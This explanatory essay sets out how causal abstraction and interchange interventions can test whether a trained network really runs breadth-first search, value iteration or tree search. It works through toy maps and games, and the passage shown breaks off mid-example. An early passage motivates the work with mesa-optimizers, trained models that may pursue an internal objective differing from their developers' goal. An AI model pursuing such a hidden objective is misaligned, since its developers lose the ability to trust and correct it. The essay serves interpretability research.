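# Causal abstraction as a standard for claiming that a neural network runs a search algorithm

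## What separates solving a search problem from running a search algorithm?

A search algorithm finds a solution by considering possible states or moves and comparing where they lead. Programmers wrote out the steps of the search algorithms used in route planners and chess programs. Training a neural network instead adjusts a large set of numbers until the network's outputs match the desired ones, without anyone specifying the steps in between. Networks trained this way can solve mazes, find paths through graphs and play board games, sometimes very well, but that alone does not show that they search.

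Causal abstraction is one proposed standard for deciding whether a network that solves a search problem does so by running a search algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm. Roughly, the algorithm, treated as a simple causal model, must correctly predict how the system responds to matching interventions.

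Some people are interested in this question because they study mesa-optimizers, trained models that themselves search for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside them. They worry that this inner objective could differ from the one the developers trained for. A loose claim that "the network searches" doesn't establish that the network runs a search or has such an objective.

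### One small map

A small map has six places, S, A, B, C, D and G, joined by six two-way roads: S–A, S–B, A–C, B–C, B–D and D–G. The task is to name the first move on a shortest path from a given start to a given goal. If there are two shortest paths, either first move is correct. The shortest path from S to G is S–B–D–G, so the right answer is B.

The crudest way to solve this problem is with a lookup table. The map has thirty ordered pairs of start and goal, so a table with thirty entries can store all the answers, and using it doesn't involve following any roads. A larger table can also handle changes to the map. Six places allow fifteen possible roads and therefore 2^15 = 32,768 different maps, so a table covering every pair on every map needs just under a million entries, which a computer can easily store. With twenty places there are more than 10^57 maps. No table could hold the answers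 for all of them, so a network that does well on large maps absent from its training data must be doing something other than looking up stored answers.

Correct answers to a search problem need not come from search. One alternative is a rule that says to go to the goal if it is next door, and otherwise to the neighbour with the most roads, taking the alphabetically first in a tie. This is a heuristic, a shortcut that often gives the right answer. It never follows a road beyond the neighbouring places, yet on this map it is right for 29 of the 30 pairs. The exception is B to G, where C, D and S tie with two roads each and the rule picks C instead of D. The rule would get a perfect score on a test that happened to leave out that pair.

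The same trouble appears in real experiments. Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on nearly this task. The input was a graph with one-way links, a start vertex (a point in the graph) and a goal vertex, and the model had to output the next vertex on a path to the goal. The path did not have to be the shortest. In randomly generated graphs, looking one or two steps ahead was usually enough, and a model trained on them did badly on graphs that needed more. When they built the training graphs so that shortcuts did not help and every depth of lookahead was equally common, a model trained on them came close to perfect on all their test sets.

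### Three ways to search

Breadth-first search explores states in order of how many moves they are from the start. On the small map it begins with S, reaches A and B at the first step, C and D at the second, and G at the third. Between steps it stores the frontier, the set of states that it reached at its latest step and will expand next. It also stores every state it has reached so far, so that it doesn't expand any of them twice, along with the state from which it reached each one. When it reaches G, it follows those records back from G to D to B to S and returns B as the first move.

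Value iteration has no frontier. It keeps a value map, a table of estimated costs or rewards with one entry per state, and updates every entry in a sweep. Here the entry V(s) estimates how many moves separate s from the goal, and the rule for a sweep is

V_new(s) = 1 + the smallest V_old(t) among the neighbours t of s,

while V(G) stays at 0. Starting from zeros everywhere, with G as the goal, the map develops like this:

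| Sweeps done | S | A | B | C | D | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Choosing a move from S means comparing the entries for A and B. These are equal for the first two sweeps, and B's is lower after the third. The values stop changing after the fourth sweep. The algorithm needs to carry only the value map from one sweep to the next. Unlike plain breadth-first search, the method also handles moves with unequal costs or uncertain outcomes, because each sweep can compute expected totals instead of counting moves.

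Tree search stores sequences of moves. The root is the current state, and each branch is a possible next move. If we leave out sequences that revisit a place, the tree from S holds two sequences after one move (A and B), three after two moves (A–C, B–C and B–D) and three after three moves (A–C–B, B–C–A and B–D–G). Only B–D–G ends at the goal, so the answer is again B. C appears in the tree once for each way of reaching it, whereas breadth-first search would keep a single record of it. In chess or Go the full tree is far too large to list, so programs for these games grow only some of its branches, estimate how good the positions at the tips are, and pass the estimates back towards the root. Between steps, they store the tree so far, with those estimates and often a count of how many times they have tried each branch.

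Given enough steps and the same tie-breaking rule, the three algorithms give the same output for every map of this kind and every pair of start and goal, so no score on the task can distinguish them.

Other algorithms are possible besides the three textbook ones. Saparov and colleagues analyzed their trained model and concluded that it held, for each vertex, a set of other vertices reachable from it, and that each layer merged these sets. If B's set contains D and D's set contains G, then one merge puts G into B's set. The distance covered can double with every merge, whereas breadth-first search advances by one move per step. Someone who considered only the three textbook algorithms could easily have credited this network with the wrong one.

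### The parts of a network

A network computes in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. An activation is a number, or vector of numbers, computed between input and output. The weights are numbers that training adjusts. After training they stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. Geiger and colleagues give a toy example of a network with four inputs, two layers of four units each, and one output. The first unit subtracts the second input from the first, then applies ReLU, which replaces a negative result with zero. Its activation is 1 when those inputs are 1 and 0, and 0 when they are 0 and 1, but its weights on them are +1 and −1 in both cases.

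In a plain feedforward network, each layer has its own weights and runs once per input, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the network can perform. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every timestep, and the activations from one timestep become part of the input to the next. This resembles search, since breadth-first search and value iteration also repeat one operation until they are done.

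Networks for graph problems often use message passing. Each vertex has a vector of activations, and in each round it collects messages from its neighbours, combines them (by adding them up, say, or by taking the smallest) and updates its vector. A sweep of value iteration works the same way, with each vertex collecting its neighbours' values, taking the smallest and adding one. Each round carries information along one edge, so on the small map nothing about G can reach S before the third round. Transformers do not have this limit because attention lets any position in the input draw on any other, which is how a merge can join sets that belong to vertices far apart in the graph.

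A network can have an architecture that suits value iteration and still run a different algorithm. Two rounds of message passing are also enough to count each neighbour's roads and pass the counts on, which is most of what the heuristic with 29 right answers requires. The architecture limits what a network can compute, and training determines which of those computations it learns.

### Marr's levels

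The standard vocabulary for this distinction comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who explained it with a cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, a chapter of his book *Vision* (1982). The first and most abstract level is what the device computes and why. A cash register performs addition because our rules for combining prices amount to addition. The second level is how it does so, which consists of a representation for the numbers, such as Arabic or binary numerals, and an algorithm, such as adding the least significant digits first and carrying. The third level is the physical form, which can vary while the algorithm stays the same. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as a cash register, and Marr mentioned a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that ran a standard algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

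"The network finds the first move on a shortest path" is a claim at Marr's top level. "It runs breadth-first search" is a claim at the second level, because it specifies a representation, which includes a frontier, and a procedure that works on that representation. A list of which units are active on which input belongs at the third level, at least if weights and activations count as the physical form. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS) describes analyses of deep learning that instead put the network's architecture at the second level and reserve the third for software and chips. When asking whether a network runs a given algorithm, it is more useful to count activations as part of the physical form, because the algorithm has to be found in them.

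Marr argued that a single computation usually allows several representations, and that even a fixed representation often allows several algorithms. This point carries over to neural networks, and it matters more than the number of levels. Marr and Poggio had distinguished four levels a few years earlier, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, and OECS reports that some philosophers of science reject strict levels altogether and prefer one integrated account of a mechanism. Marr also complained that artificial intelligence researchers had long mistaken a program that performed a task for a theory of the task, without separating what the program did from how it did it.

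Marr thought behaviour could be useful evidence about algorithms. Different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or lack information, and experiments on human perception convinced him and Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for stereo vision. Similarly, we can identify the heuristic on the small map by its error on the pair B and G, and a lookup table by its errors after a new road is built. Algorithms that are always right are harder to tell apart this way.

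### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, calls two theories of a process weakly equivalent when they specify different mechanisms that produce the same input-output behaviour. Two computer systems are strongly equivalent only if they also produce that behaviour "by means of the same algorithm and data structure". On the small map, the thirty-entry table and breadth-first search are weakly equivalent, as are breadth-first search and value iteration. To say that a network runs breadth-first search is to claim strong equivalence, but a perfect score supports only a claim of weak equivalence.

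Pylyshyn's version of the strong relation requires two systems with the same algorithm to share the same basic operations, which he called the functional architecture. A system without those operations can imitate them by combining its own, but then the strong equivalence holds only for the imitated machine. Read strictly, this means a network whose basic operations are multiplication, addition and ReLU never runs breadth-first search directly. It could at best build a step such as "expand the frontier" out of many smaller operations, and whoever claims this would have to say which activations make up each step.

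The steps in a description can also be too large. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, takes up a warning from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve puzzles, that a description is superficial, even if true, when one of its operations itself involves problem-solving. An account of a game-playing network would have this fault if it treated "layer 12 selects the best line of play" as a single step, because all of the search, if there is any, could be going on inside that step.

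Psychologists have long used timing as evidence for this kind of strong claim. Pylyshyn gives a case in which two theories predict the same response times. One plugs numbers into an equation, while the other attributes longer times to more operations. He expects nearly everyone to prefer the second theory. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn also asks why a calculator might be especially fast at the logarithm of 1. The answer depends on whether the calculator already has that result stored. Timing is less useful for a feedforward network, which goes through the same layers whether the goal is two moves away or ten.

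Intermediate states are better evidence. People who think aloud while solving a problem reveal some of their intermediate steps, and Pylyshyn counts any sign of such states as proof that the process is not one primitive operation. But people miss steps and make up reasons afterwards. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that none of the usual evidence, including processing times and verbal reports, can decide between rival computational models of the mind unless the states in the models correlate with types of brain state.

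This is hard to do with brains. With artificial networks, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can record and alter every activation, limited only by computing power. Recording activations is not enough to show that a network runs a search algorithm. Suppose someone trains a second, small model to read the frontier of a breadth-first search from a network's activations, and it succeeds. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this kind of result to recovering a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Good enough instruments might recover the word, but the pond makes no use of it. Similarly, the activations could encode the frontier while the output depends on something else. To test whether the network uses the frontier, researchers have to change it in the middle of a run and see whether the answer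 changes as breadth-first search predicts.

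## What does it mean for an algorithm to be a causal abstraction of a network?

Changing the frontier in the middle of a run is a test only if we know exactly what breadth-first search would do next. We work this out by writing the algorithm as a causal model. Search algorithms have many variables, so we start with a much smaller algorithm that adds three numbers.

### Causal models and interventions

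A causal model is a set of variables with a rule that computes each of them from others. The Stanford AI Lab, in an introduction to the subject, imagines a network that adds three numbers without error. Someone suspects that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. As a causal model with inputs X, Y and Z, the suspected algorithm is

S1 = X + Y
W = Z
S2 = S1 + W

where S2 is the output. On the input (1, 3, 5) the rules give S1 = 4, W = 5 and S2 = 9.

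An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant and leaves all the other rules unchanged. If we set S1 to 9 on the input (1, 3, 5), the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. The first two inputs remain 1 and 3, although they no longer add up to S1.

A network is a causal model too. Each activation is a variable, and the weights and ReLU make up its rule. In this sense we already know every cause and effect inside the network, but there may be billions of variables, and none of them is labeled "first partial sum" or anything similar.

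An algorithm that repeats a step needs a separate copy of its variables for each repetition. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) does this for bubble sort, which repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Its model has one row of variables for the list after each pass, and further variables for the comparisons within a pass. Four sweeps of value iteration on the small map would need thirty variables for the value map alone, six before the first sweep and six after each one.

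### Translating the network's states

To compare the two causal models we need an alignment, which matches each algorithm variable with a part of the network and specifies which activations in that part correspond to which values. Applied to every part at once, the alignment gives a function, usually written τ, that turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. It also gives a function ω that turns an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on the algorithm. The central requirement is

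τ(state of the network after intervention i) = state of the algorithm after intervention ω(i).

On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. Both routes must end in the same algorithm state for every intervention that has a translation. Supplying an input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so the network must also get the right answers in ordinary runs.

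Constructive abstraction also requires the alignment to give each algorithm variable its own, non-overlapping part of the network, and the variable's value must depend on that part alone. Some activations may belong to no part. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment of this kind amounts to ignoring some activations, grouping the others, and treating different settings of a group's activations as the same algorithm value. The last step is usually unavoidable, because activations are real numbers and an algorithm variable may have only two values.

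Treating different activations as one value can hide differences that affect the output. *Causal Abstraction* gives the example of a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. Its three hidden units compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 + x2), and its output is half their sum. The proposed algorithm has a yes-or-no variable for whether x1 is at least as large as x2, and outputs x1 if it is and x2 otherwise. Geiger and colleagues match this variable with the first two units and present the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. The algorithm and the network agree on every ordinary input, but they can disagree after an intervention. Suppose the input is (1, 2) and we replace the values of the first two units with those from a run on (3, 1), which sets the algorithm's variable to yes. The algorithm then outputs 1, while the network outputs (2 + 0 + 3)/2 =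 2.5. The example therefore fails the definition, because the network's output depends on the size of the difference between x1 and x2, which the yes-or-no variable leaves out.

Every network has a trivial causal abstraction, a model with only an input and an output whose one rule is the network's own input-output function. This abstraction establishes only weak equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense. A claim about an algorithm goes beyond input-output behavior only through the algorithm's intermediate variables, so anyone who claims that a network runs breadth-first search has to say which of those variables the claim covers.

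The requirement predates its use on neural networks. According to *Causal Abstraction*, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues defined it in 2017, under the name "exact transformation", to let two causal models describe the same situation consistently. Geiger and colleagues trace the idea of clustering detailed variables into coarser ones back at least to Iwasaki and Simon in 1994, and credit Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern (2019), among others, with stating constructive abstraction explicitly. Beckers and Halpern also gave examples of exact transformations that are not constructive. Other researchers applied these ideas to weather patterns and human brains. In 2021, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, by Geiger, Lu and colleagues, turned the theory into a procedure for neural networks, in which researchers write a candidate algorithm as a causal model, search for an alignment, and test it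 by swapping activations between runs. *Causal Abstraction* later extended the theory to variables spread over overlapping sets of neurons. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard built on this line of work to propose a definition of implementing an algorithm.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, find no consensus on which of several closely related notions of abstraction suits which situation. They also propose a stricter version of constructive abstraction. The algorithm and the network must agree under interventions, and each rule of the algorithm must also correspond to a piece of the network.

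### Swapping activations between runs

We don't know in advance which activations in a part of the network stand for "9", so we can't set them directly. An interchange intervention takes them from another run of the network. The researcher runs the network on a base input and on a source input, copies the activations of one part from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run finish. Making the corresponding swap in the algorithm gives the prediction for the network's output. Many interpretability researchers call the operation on the network activation patching.

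In the Stanford AI Lab example, the base input is (1, 3, 5) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). S1 is 4 in the base run and 9 in the source run. Copying the 9 into the base run of the algorithm gives 9 + 5 = 14. Suppose we think that a group of activations called L3 plays the role of S1 in the network. We copy L3 from the source run into the base run, and if the network outputs 14, that is evidence for the match. Neither input has 14 as its correct sum, so a network that handled L3 in some other way would be unlikely to produce it. Other possibilities would show up as other numbers:

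| What the copied part supplies to the sum | Output after the swap |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9 |
| Third input | 10 |
| Second input | 11 |
| First input | 12 |
| Second and third inputs | 12 |
| First and third inputs | 13 |
| First and second inputs | 14 |
| All three inputs | 15 |

An output of 12 would fit two of these possibilities, so one pair of inputs can't always identify what a part does. To establish that S1 matches L3, the 2021 procedure requires the two outputs to agree for every base and every source. If the three numbers in each input are whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, and testing W takes another million swaps. In a densely connected network, L3 may receive information about the third number and even correlate with it. But if the swaps always produce the predicted outputs, that information is, as Geiger and colleagues put it,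 "not causally represented" there.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that come out as the algorithm predicts:

IIA = average over base inputs b and source inputs s of [N(b, L from s) = A(b, V from s)].

N(b, L from s) is the network's output on b after copying part L from its run on s, and A(b, V from s) is the algorithm's output on b after copying the matching variable V. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA equals ordinary accuracy on the task. The Stanford AI Lab points out that a network can have perfect accuracy and imperfect IIA. On a task with true-or-false answers, random guessing gives an IIA of about 50%, and researchers treat scores between 50% and 100% as measures of approximate abstraction.

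### Reading a variable out is not enough

The small model that read the frontier from a network's activations was a probe. Geiger and colleagues built an addition network that lets us check by hand that a network need not use what a probe reads. It has three hidden units. The first adds the first two inputs, the second adds all three, and the third copies the third input. The output is the second unit's value, and the other two units have no effect on it.

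A probe would read S1 from the first unit and W from the third with perfect accuracy, which makes it look as if the network runs the suspected algorithm. On the input (1, 3, 5), the hidden units are 4, 9 and 5. If we replace the first unit's value with its value from the run on (4, 5, 6), the units become 9, 9 and 5, but the output is still 9 instead of the predicted 14. Over all million pairs, the IIA is 6.7%, because the swap gives the predicted output only when the first two numbers have the same sum in both inputs.

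Making the probe more powerful doesn't help. *Causal Abstraction* notes that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures only how much information about a variable the activations contain. The early layers of a maze-solving network may well contain the entire maze, and a powerful enough probe could itself compute any frontier from that. Probes are still useful because a large network has an astronomical number of possible alignments, and the Stanford AI Lab describes using probes to choose which ones to test with swaps.

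Causal scrubbing, a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, also copies activations between runs, but it tests whether the output stays the same. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the researcher starts with a hypothesis about which connections in the network matter and which algorithm variable each part represents. The method then replaces all the activations, using random inputs for connections that supposedly don't matter and, for those that do, random inputs on which the algorithm variable has the same value. For the base (1, 3, 5), the part matched with S1 might get its activations from (2, 2, 7), because 2 + 2 is also 4, and the output should still be 9. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after the replacements. The method would detect the problem with the addition network just described, because the unit that holds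 the total would count as irrelevant and get a random value. But the researcher uses the algorithm only to choose the replacement inputs and never intervenes on it, so, according to *Causal Abstraction*, causal scrubbing doesn't establish that interventions on the algorithm and the network correspond.

### Distributed alignment search

All the alignments so far match a variable with whole neurons. A network may instead spread each variable over several neurons, so that every neuron takes part in representing several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that takes two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units are, to two decimals,

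H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

and the output is "true" if H1 + H2 is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for (1, 1), 1.28 for (1, 0), 0.60 for (0, 1) and 0 for (0, 0), so the network is always right.

The obvious algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then combines them. Suppose we match the first variable with H1 and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, copying p = 1 from the source into the base run, where q is already 1, gives "true". In the network, the same swap changes H1 to 0.60 and leaves H2 at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, and the output is "false".

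This swap refutes the alignment but not the algorithm. The two hidden units are p and q rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating the point (H1, H2) back by 20 degrees recovers p and q. We can then copy the first coordinate from the source run, which gives (1, 1), and rotate the result forward by 20 degrees. The hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the output is "true", as predicted.

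In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable gets. For a base activation vector h_b and a source activation vector h_s, a rotation R defines the swap

h_new = R⁻¹(R h_b, with the chosen coordinates taken from R h_s).

The network then finishes its run from h_new. The method compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts R in small steps, by gradient descent, so that the two agree more often. The network's weights stay fixed. R is an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes the activations so that we can swap the algorithm's variables separately. Geiger and colleagues note that other invertible functions could also work in principle, though a flexible enough alignment map could make almost any network appear to match almost any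 algorithm.

The main experiment used a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and one for the second. A small three-layer network learned the task perfectly. At its first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the best setting. A brute-force search through groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. A different algorithm, which solves the task equally well but stores the identity of the first object, had an IIA under DAS between 0.49 and 0.55 everywhere it was tested, which is about chance. The scores are the best of three runs and come from training data, so they may be somewhat inflated, but this would hardly explain a gap that large.

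A second experiment shows that even a perfect IIA can be misleading. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it in a single word. For example, if someone is in a taxi, they are in a car. DAS found coordinates with an IIA of 1.00 for the relation between the two words. But a second rotation split these coordinates into one set for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The network was storing the two words side by side, and replacing both words has the same effect as replacing the relation between them. When Geiger and colleagues tried to split the first network's equality variable into the identities of the objects, the IIA stayed at about 0.5, which suggests that the first network had computed whether the objects match.

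Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which did no better than chance on the equality task. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input, because these contained many more random mechanisms to choose from. They take the experiment as a check that DAS can't construct new behaviour from random structure. The results also mean that a high IIA is weaker evidence in a very wide layer than in a narrow one, unless DAS fails to raise the IIA in a random network of the same size.

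DAS needs a separate fit for every location a researcher wants to try, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first compares how swaps at many locations change the output, uses this to shortlist promising ones, and runs DAS only there. On a multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, this made the search about twenty times faster with similar accuracy.

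### What a high IIA leaves open

The definition covers every intervention that has a translation, but an experiment usually tests only a sample, which can easily miss a failure. For example, the network with inputs p and q has four possible input combinations, and so sixteen ordered pairs of them. Under the wrong alignment, which matches the first variable to H1, fifteen of the sixteen swaps come out as the algorithm predicts, an IIA of 94%. The exception is the pair worked through above. Someone who tested ten different pairs at random would have a three in eight chance of missing it.

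Researchers can test every case when a task is very small. *Causal Abstraction* includes a handmade network for the task with two pairs of objects, where each object has one of three shapes. There are 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source for each variable, and 531,441 cases in which both variables come from different sources at once. The network passes all of them. For shortest paths on six places, there are nearly a million combinations of map, start and goal, and so nearly 10^12 pairs. Chang and colleagues note that high IIA supports a match on the pairs that researchers evaluated, but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

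IIA also compares only the output, whereas the definition compares the whole state. In the addition network, swapping S1 should leave the part matched with W unchanged. If the swap also changed that part and later layers compensated, the IIA could still be perfect. The difference is larger for search, because most of the predictions concern intermediate steps. Altering the value map after the second sweep should produce one particular value map after the third, but IIA checks only the final move. No place on the small map has more than three neighbours, so a network could often give the predicted move after a swap even if its intermediate values were wrong.

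Finally, interchange interventions use only activations that some input produces. *Causal Abstraction* defines no translation for other activations, whereas Beckers and Halpern required one for every possible state of a part. If the addition network is only given numbers up to 9, no swap can put a partial sum of 25 into L3, so even a perfect IIA doesn't show what the network would do with that sum. The translation can also fail for activations that do occur. Two inputs might produce identical activations in a part even though the algorithm variable has a different value for each. No consistent translation then exists, and the abstraction fails. Researchers can run a swapping experiment by specifying only which activations to copy, without writing down a translation, so they can get a high score without noticing the conflict.

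## What would have to be inside a network for it to run breadth-first search, value iteration or tree search?

A search algorithm carries a whole table or tree from step to step, rather than a single number such as a partial sum. To test whether a network runs one, a researcher must first decide which entries in the table or tree to treat as separate variables, then write down the rule for computing each. The names "breadth-first search", "value iteration" and "tree search" don't settle all of these choices.

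A small map has seven places and seven one-way roads: S–A, S–B, A–C, B–D, C–G, D–E and E–G. Each road takes one move. The task is to name the first move on a shortest path from S to G, and S is the only place with a choice of moves. The path through A takes three moves and the path through B takes four, so the answer is A.

### Breadth-first search

Breadth-first search can start at either end. If it starts at G and follows the roads backwards, each place's label is its distance to the goal, which makes the labels easy to compare with a value map. The causal model then has two variables for each place v and step t. F_t(v) is 1 if v is in the frontier and 0 if it is not. The distance label d_t(v) is blank until the search reaches v. At step 0, G is in the frontier with the label 0, and every other place is outside it with a blank label. The update rules are

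F_{t+1}(v) = 1 if d_t(v) is blank and a road leads from v to some w with F_t(w) = 1, and 0 otherwise

d_{t+1}(v) = t + 1 if F_{t+1}(v) = 1, and d_t(v) otherwise.

The last variable holds the move, which is the neighbour of S with the lowest label. A blank label counts as infinitely high, and ties go to the neighbour that comes first alphabetically.

A forward search from S gives the same answer, but its frontiers are different. They are A and B, then C and D, then E and G. A claim that a network runs breadth-first search therefore has to include the direction of the search.

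A claim that a network runs breadth-first search also has to specify whether the algorithm keeps a frontier. *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (Veličković, Ying and colleagues, 2019) trained networks to imitate graph algorithms step by step. Its breadth-first search stores a single bit per node, which becomes 1 if it was already 1 or if a neighbour's bit is 1. This version only finds which nodes the search can reach. We could work out the frontier by comparing two successive steps, but no rule in the algorithm uses it, so there is no frontier variable to intervene on.

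The same edit affects the two versions differently. Suppose we run both backwards from G and erase C after the first step. In the one-bit version, G still has a 1, so C gets its bit back at the next step and A gets its bit one step late. In the version with a frontier, G has already left the frontier and won't expand again, so C and A never get marked.

### Value iteration

Value iteration has one variable per place and sweep. Its general rule, the Bellman update, is

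V_new(s) = the smallest, over the moves m available at s, of [cost of m + Σ P(t | s, m) · V_old(t)],

where P(t | s, m) is the probability that move m leads from s to t, and the sum runs over all places t. When every move costs 1 and has a certain outcome, this becomes the rule from the small map, except that the neighbours of s are now only the places that a road from s leads to. Any place other than G without a road out gets an infinite value.

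The table shows both algorithms on the seven places. Each cell gives the breadth-first search label, then the entry in a value map that started with all zeros.

| Step or sweep | Frontier | S | A | B | C | D | E | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | G | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | C, E | – / 1 | – / 1 | – / 1 | 1 / 1 | – / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
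| 2 | A, D | – / 2 | 2 / 2 | – / 2 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | S, B | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

After three steps the two tables agree. C and E have 1, A and D have 2, and S and B have 3, so both algorithms choose A from S.

Before that, a blank in one table corresponds to a number that is still too low in the other. This might look like a way to tell the algorithms apart, but it comes only from the starting values. If value iteration starts with infinity everywhere except at G, its finite entries after each sweep are exactly the labels of breadth-first search. It is then nearly the same as the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths, which Veličković and colleagues wrote as

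x_new(i) = min( x(i), the smallest x(j) + e(j, i) among the neighbours j of i ),

where e(j, i) is the cost of the edge and x starts at 0 for the source node and infinity elsewhere. On unit costs, no reading of the tables during ordinary runs can separate this from breadth-first search, though an intervention in the middle of a run can.

Distances also make a separate record of reachability unnecessary. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer graph network to output each node's distance from a source node and whether the source could reach it at all. The second task was supposed to be breadth-first search, and the network got it right on every test graph. But its reachability output was its internal distance value multiplied by a negative weight, plus a constant, so the network did not have to compute the separate reachability bits that an experimenter might look for.

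### How much detail to include

A causal model of a search can be finer or coarser than these. Geiger and colleagues show this with bubble sort, first dropping the variables for single comparisons and keeping only the list after each pass. Then they merge all the passes, so that each position in the list has one variable whose value is the item that ends up there. The resulting model has no intermediate lists, only a set of equations that the sorted list satisfies.

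Value iteration can also be modelled at finer and coarser levels. A finer model than the table would have a variable for each comparison within a sweep, such as "A's value is lower than B's". The coarsest model has one entry per place, with V(G) = 0 and, everywhere else, V(s) = 1 + the smallest V(t) among the neighbours t of s. The finished labels of breadth-first search satisfy these equations too. If a network passes swapping tests on the coarsest model, that is evidence that it computes distances to the goal and moves to the neighbour with the lowest one, but not evidence about how it found the distances.

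To claim that a network runs one of the two algorithms, a researcher must also locate the intermediate tables in it. The tables need not be one layer apart, since a single step of an algorithm may take several rounds of message passing, as *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

### Tree search

The seven places are too simple to show much about tree search, because the tree from S is just two chains. A two-player game is better. Suppose we can play left or right, and the opponent then has two replies to each. An evaluation scores the four resulting positions from our point of view:

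| Our move | Scores after the two replies | Backed-up value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 3 and 5 | 3 |
| Right | 2 and 9 | 2 |

This is minimax search to a depth of two. The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for us, so the backed-up value of each move is the smaller of its two scores. We then choose the move with the larger backed-up value, which is the left one. The causal model has four variables for the leaf values, two for the backed-up values and one for the chosen move.

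A network could easily fail to match the model's predictions. Raising the 2 to a 4 should change the move to right, because the backed-up value of right becomes 4. Changing the 9 to any other number should never change the move, because right can't be worth more than 2 while the reply worth 2 is available. If we raise the 2 to a 4 but hold the backed-up value of right at 2, the move should remain left, because a leaf can affect the move only through the value of its own branch. A network that had learned to recognise good moves directly might choose left in this position without having any part that behaves like a leaf.

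Alpha-beta pruning is a variant of minimax that skips branches that can't affect the choice. After scoring left at 3 and the first reply to right at 2, it skips the second reply. Its causal model for this position therefore has no active variable for that reply, where plain minimax has one with the value 9.

Monte Carlo tree search also stores how often it has tried each branch. In each round it goes down the tree, preferring branches with a high average result but adding a bonus for those with few visits. It evaluates a new position at the end of the path, then updates the averages and visit counts along that path. When the search ends, many versions play the move with the most visits. Suppose two moves then have 60 and 40 visits. Swapping their counts should change the move played, but swapping their averages should not. Swapping the averages earlier in the search should change which branches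 are visited next, which may change the final move. An account of a network that included averages but neither visit counts nor anything that played their role would describe a different kind of tree search.

This algorithm is harder to align with a network than the others for two reasons. First, its random choices have to be inputs to the causal model; otherwise the model predicts only probabilities. Second, the list of variables isn't fixed in advance, because the values found so far determine which branches the tree grows. For breadth-first search and value iteration, a researcher can look for "A's entry" in every run on the same graph. For a growing tree, the researcher has to decide whether a part of the network represents a particular position in the game or a storage slot that can hold different positions in different runs.

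### Copying the whole map or one entry

Now suppose we have found activations in a network that seem to hold the finished value map, and we want to test this with interchange interventions. The base input is the graph above. The source input has a road C–D in place of C–G and is otherwise the same. Its finished map differs at S, A and C:

| Input | S | A | B | C | D | E | G | Move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
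| Base | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Source | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | B |

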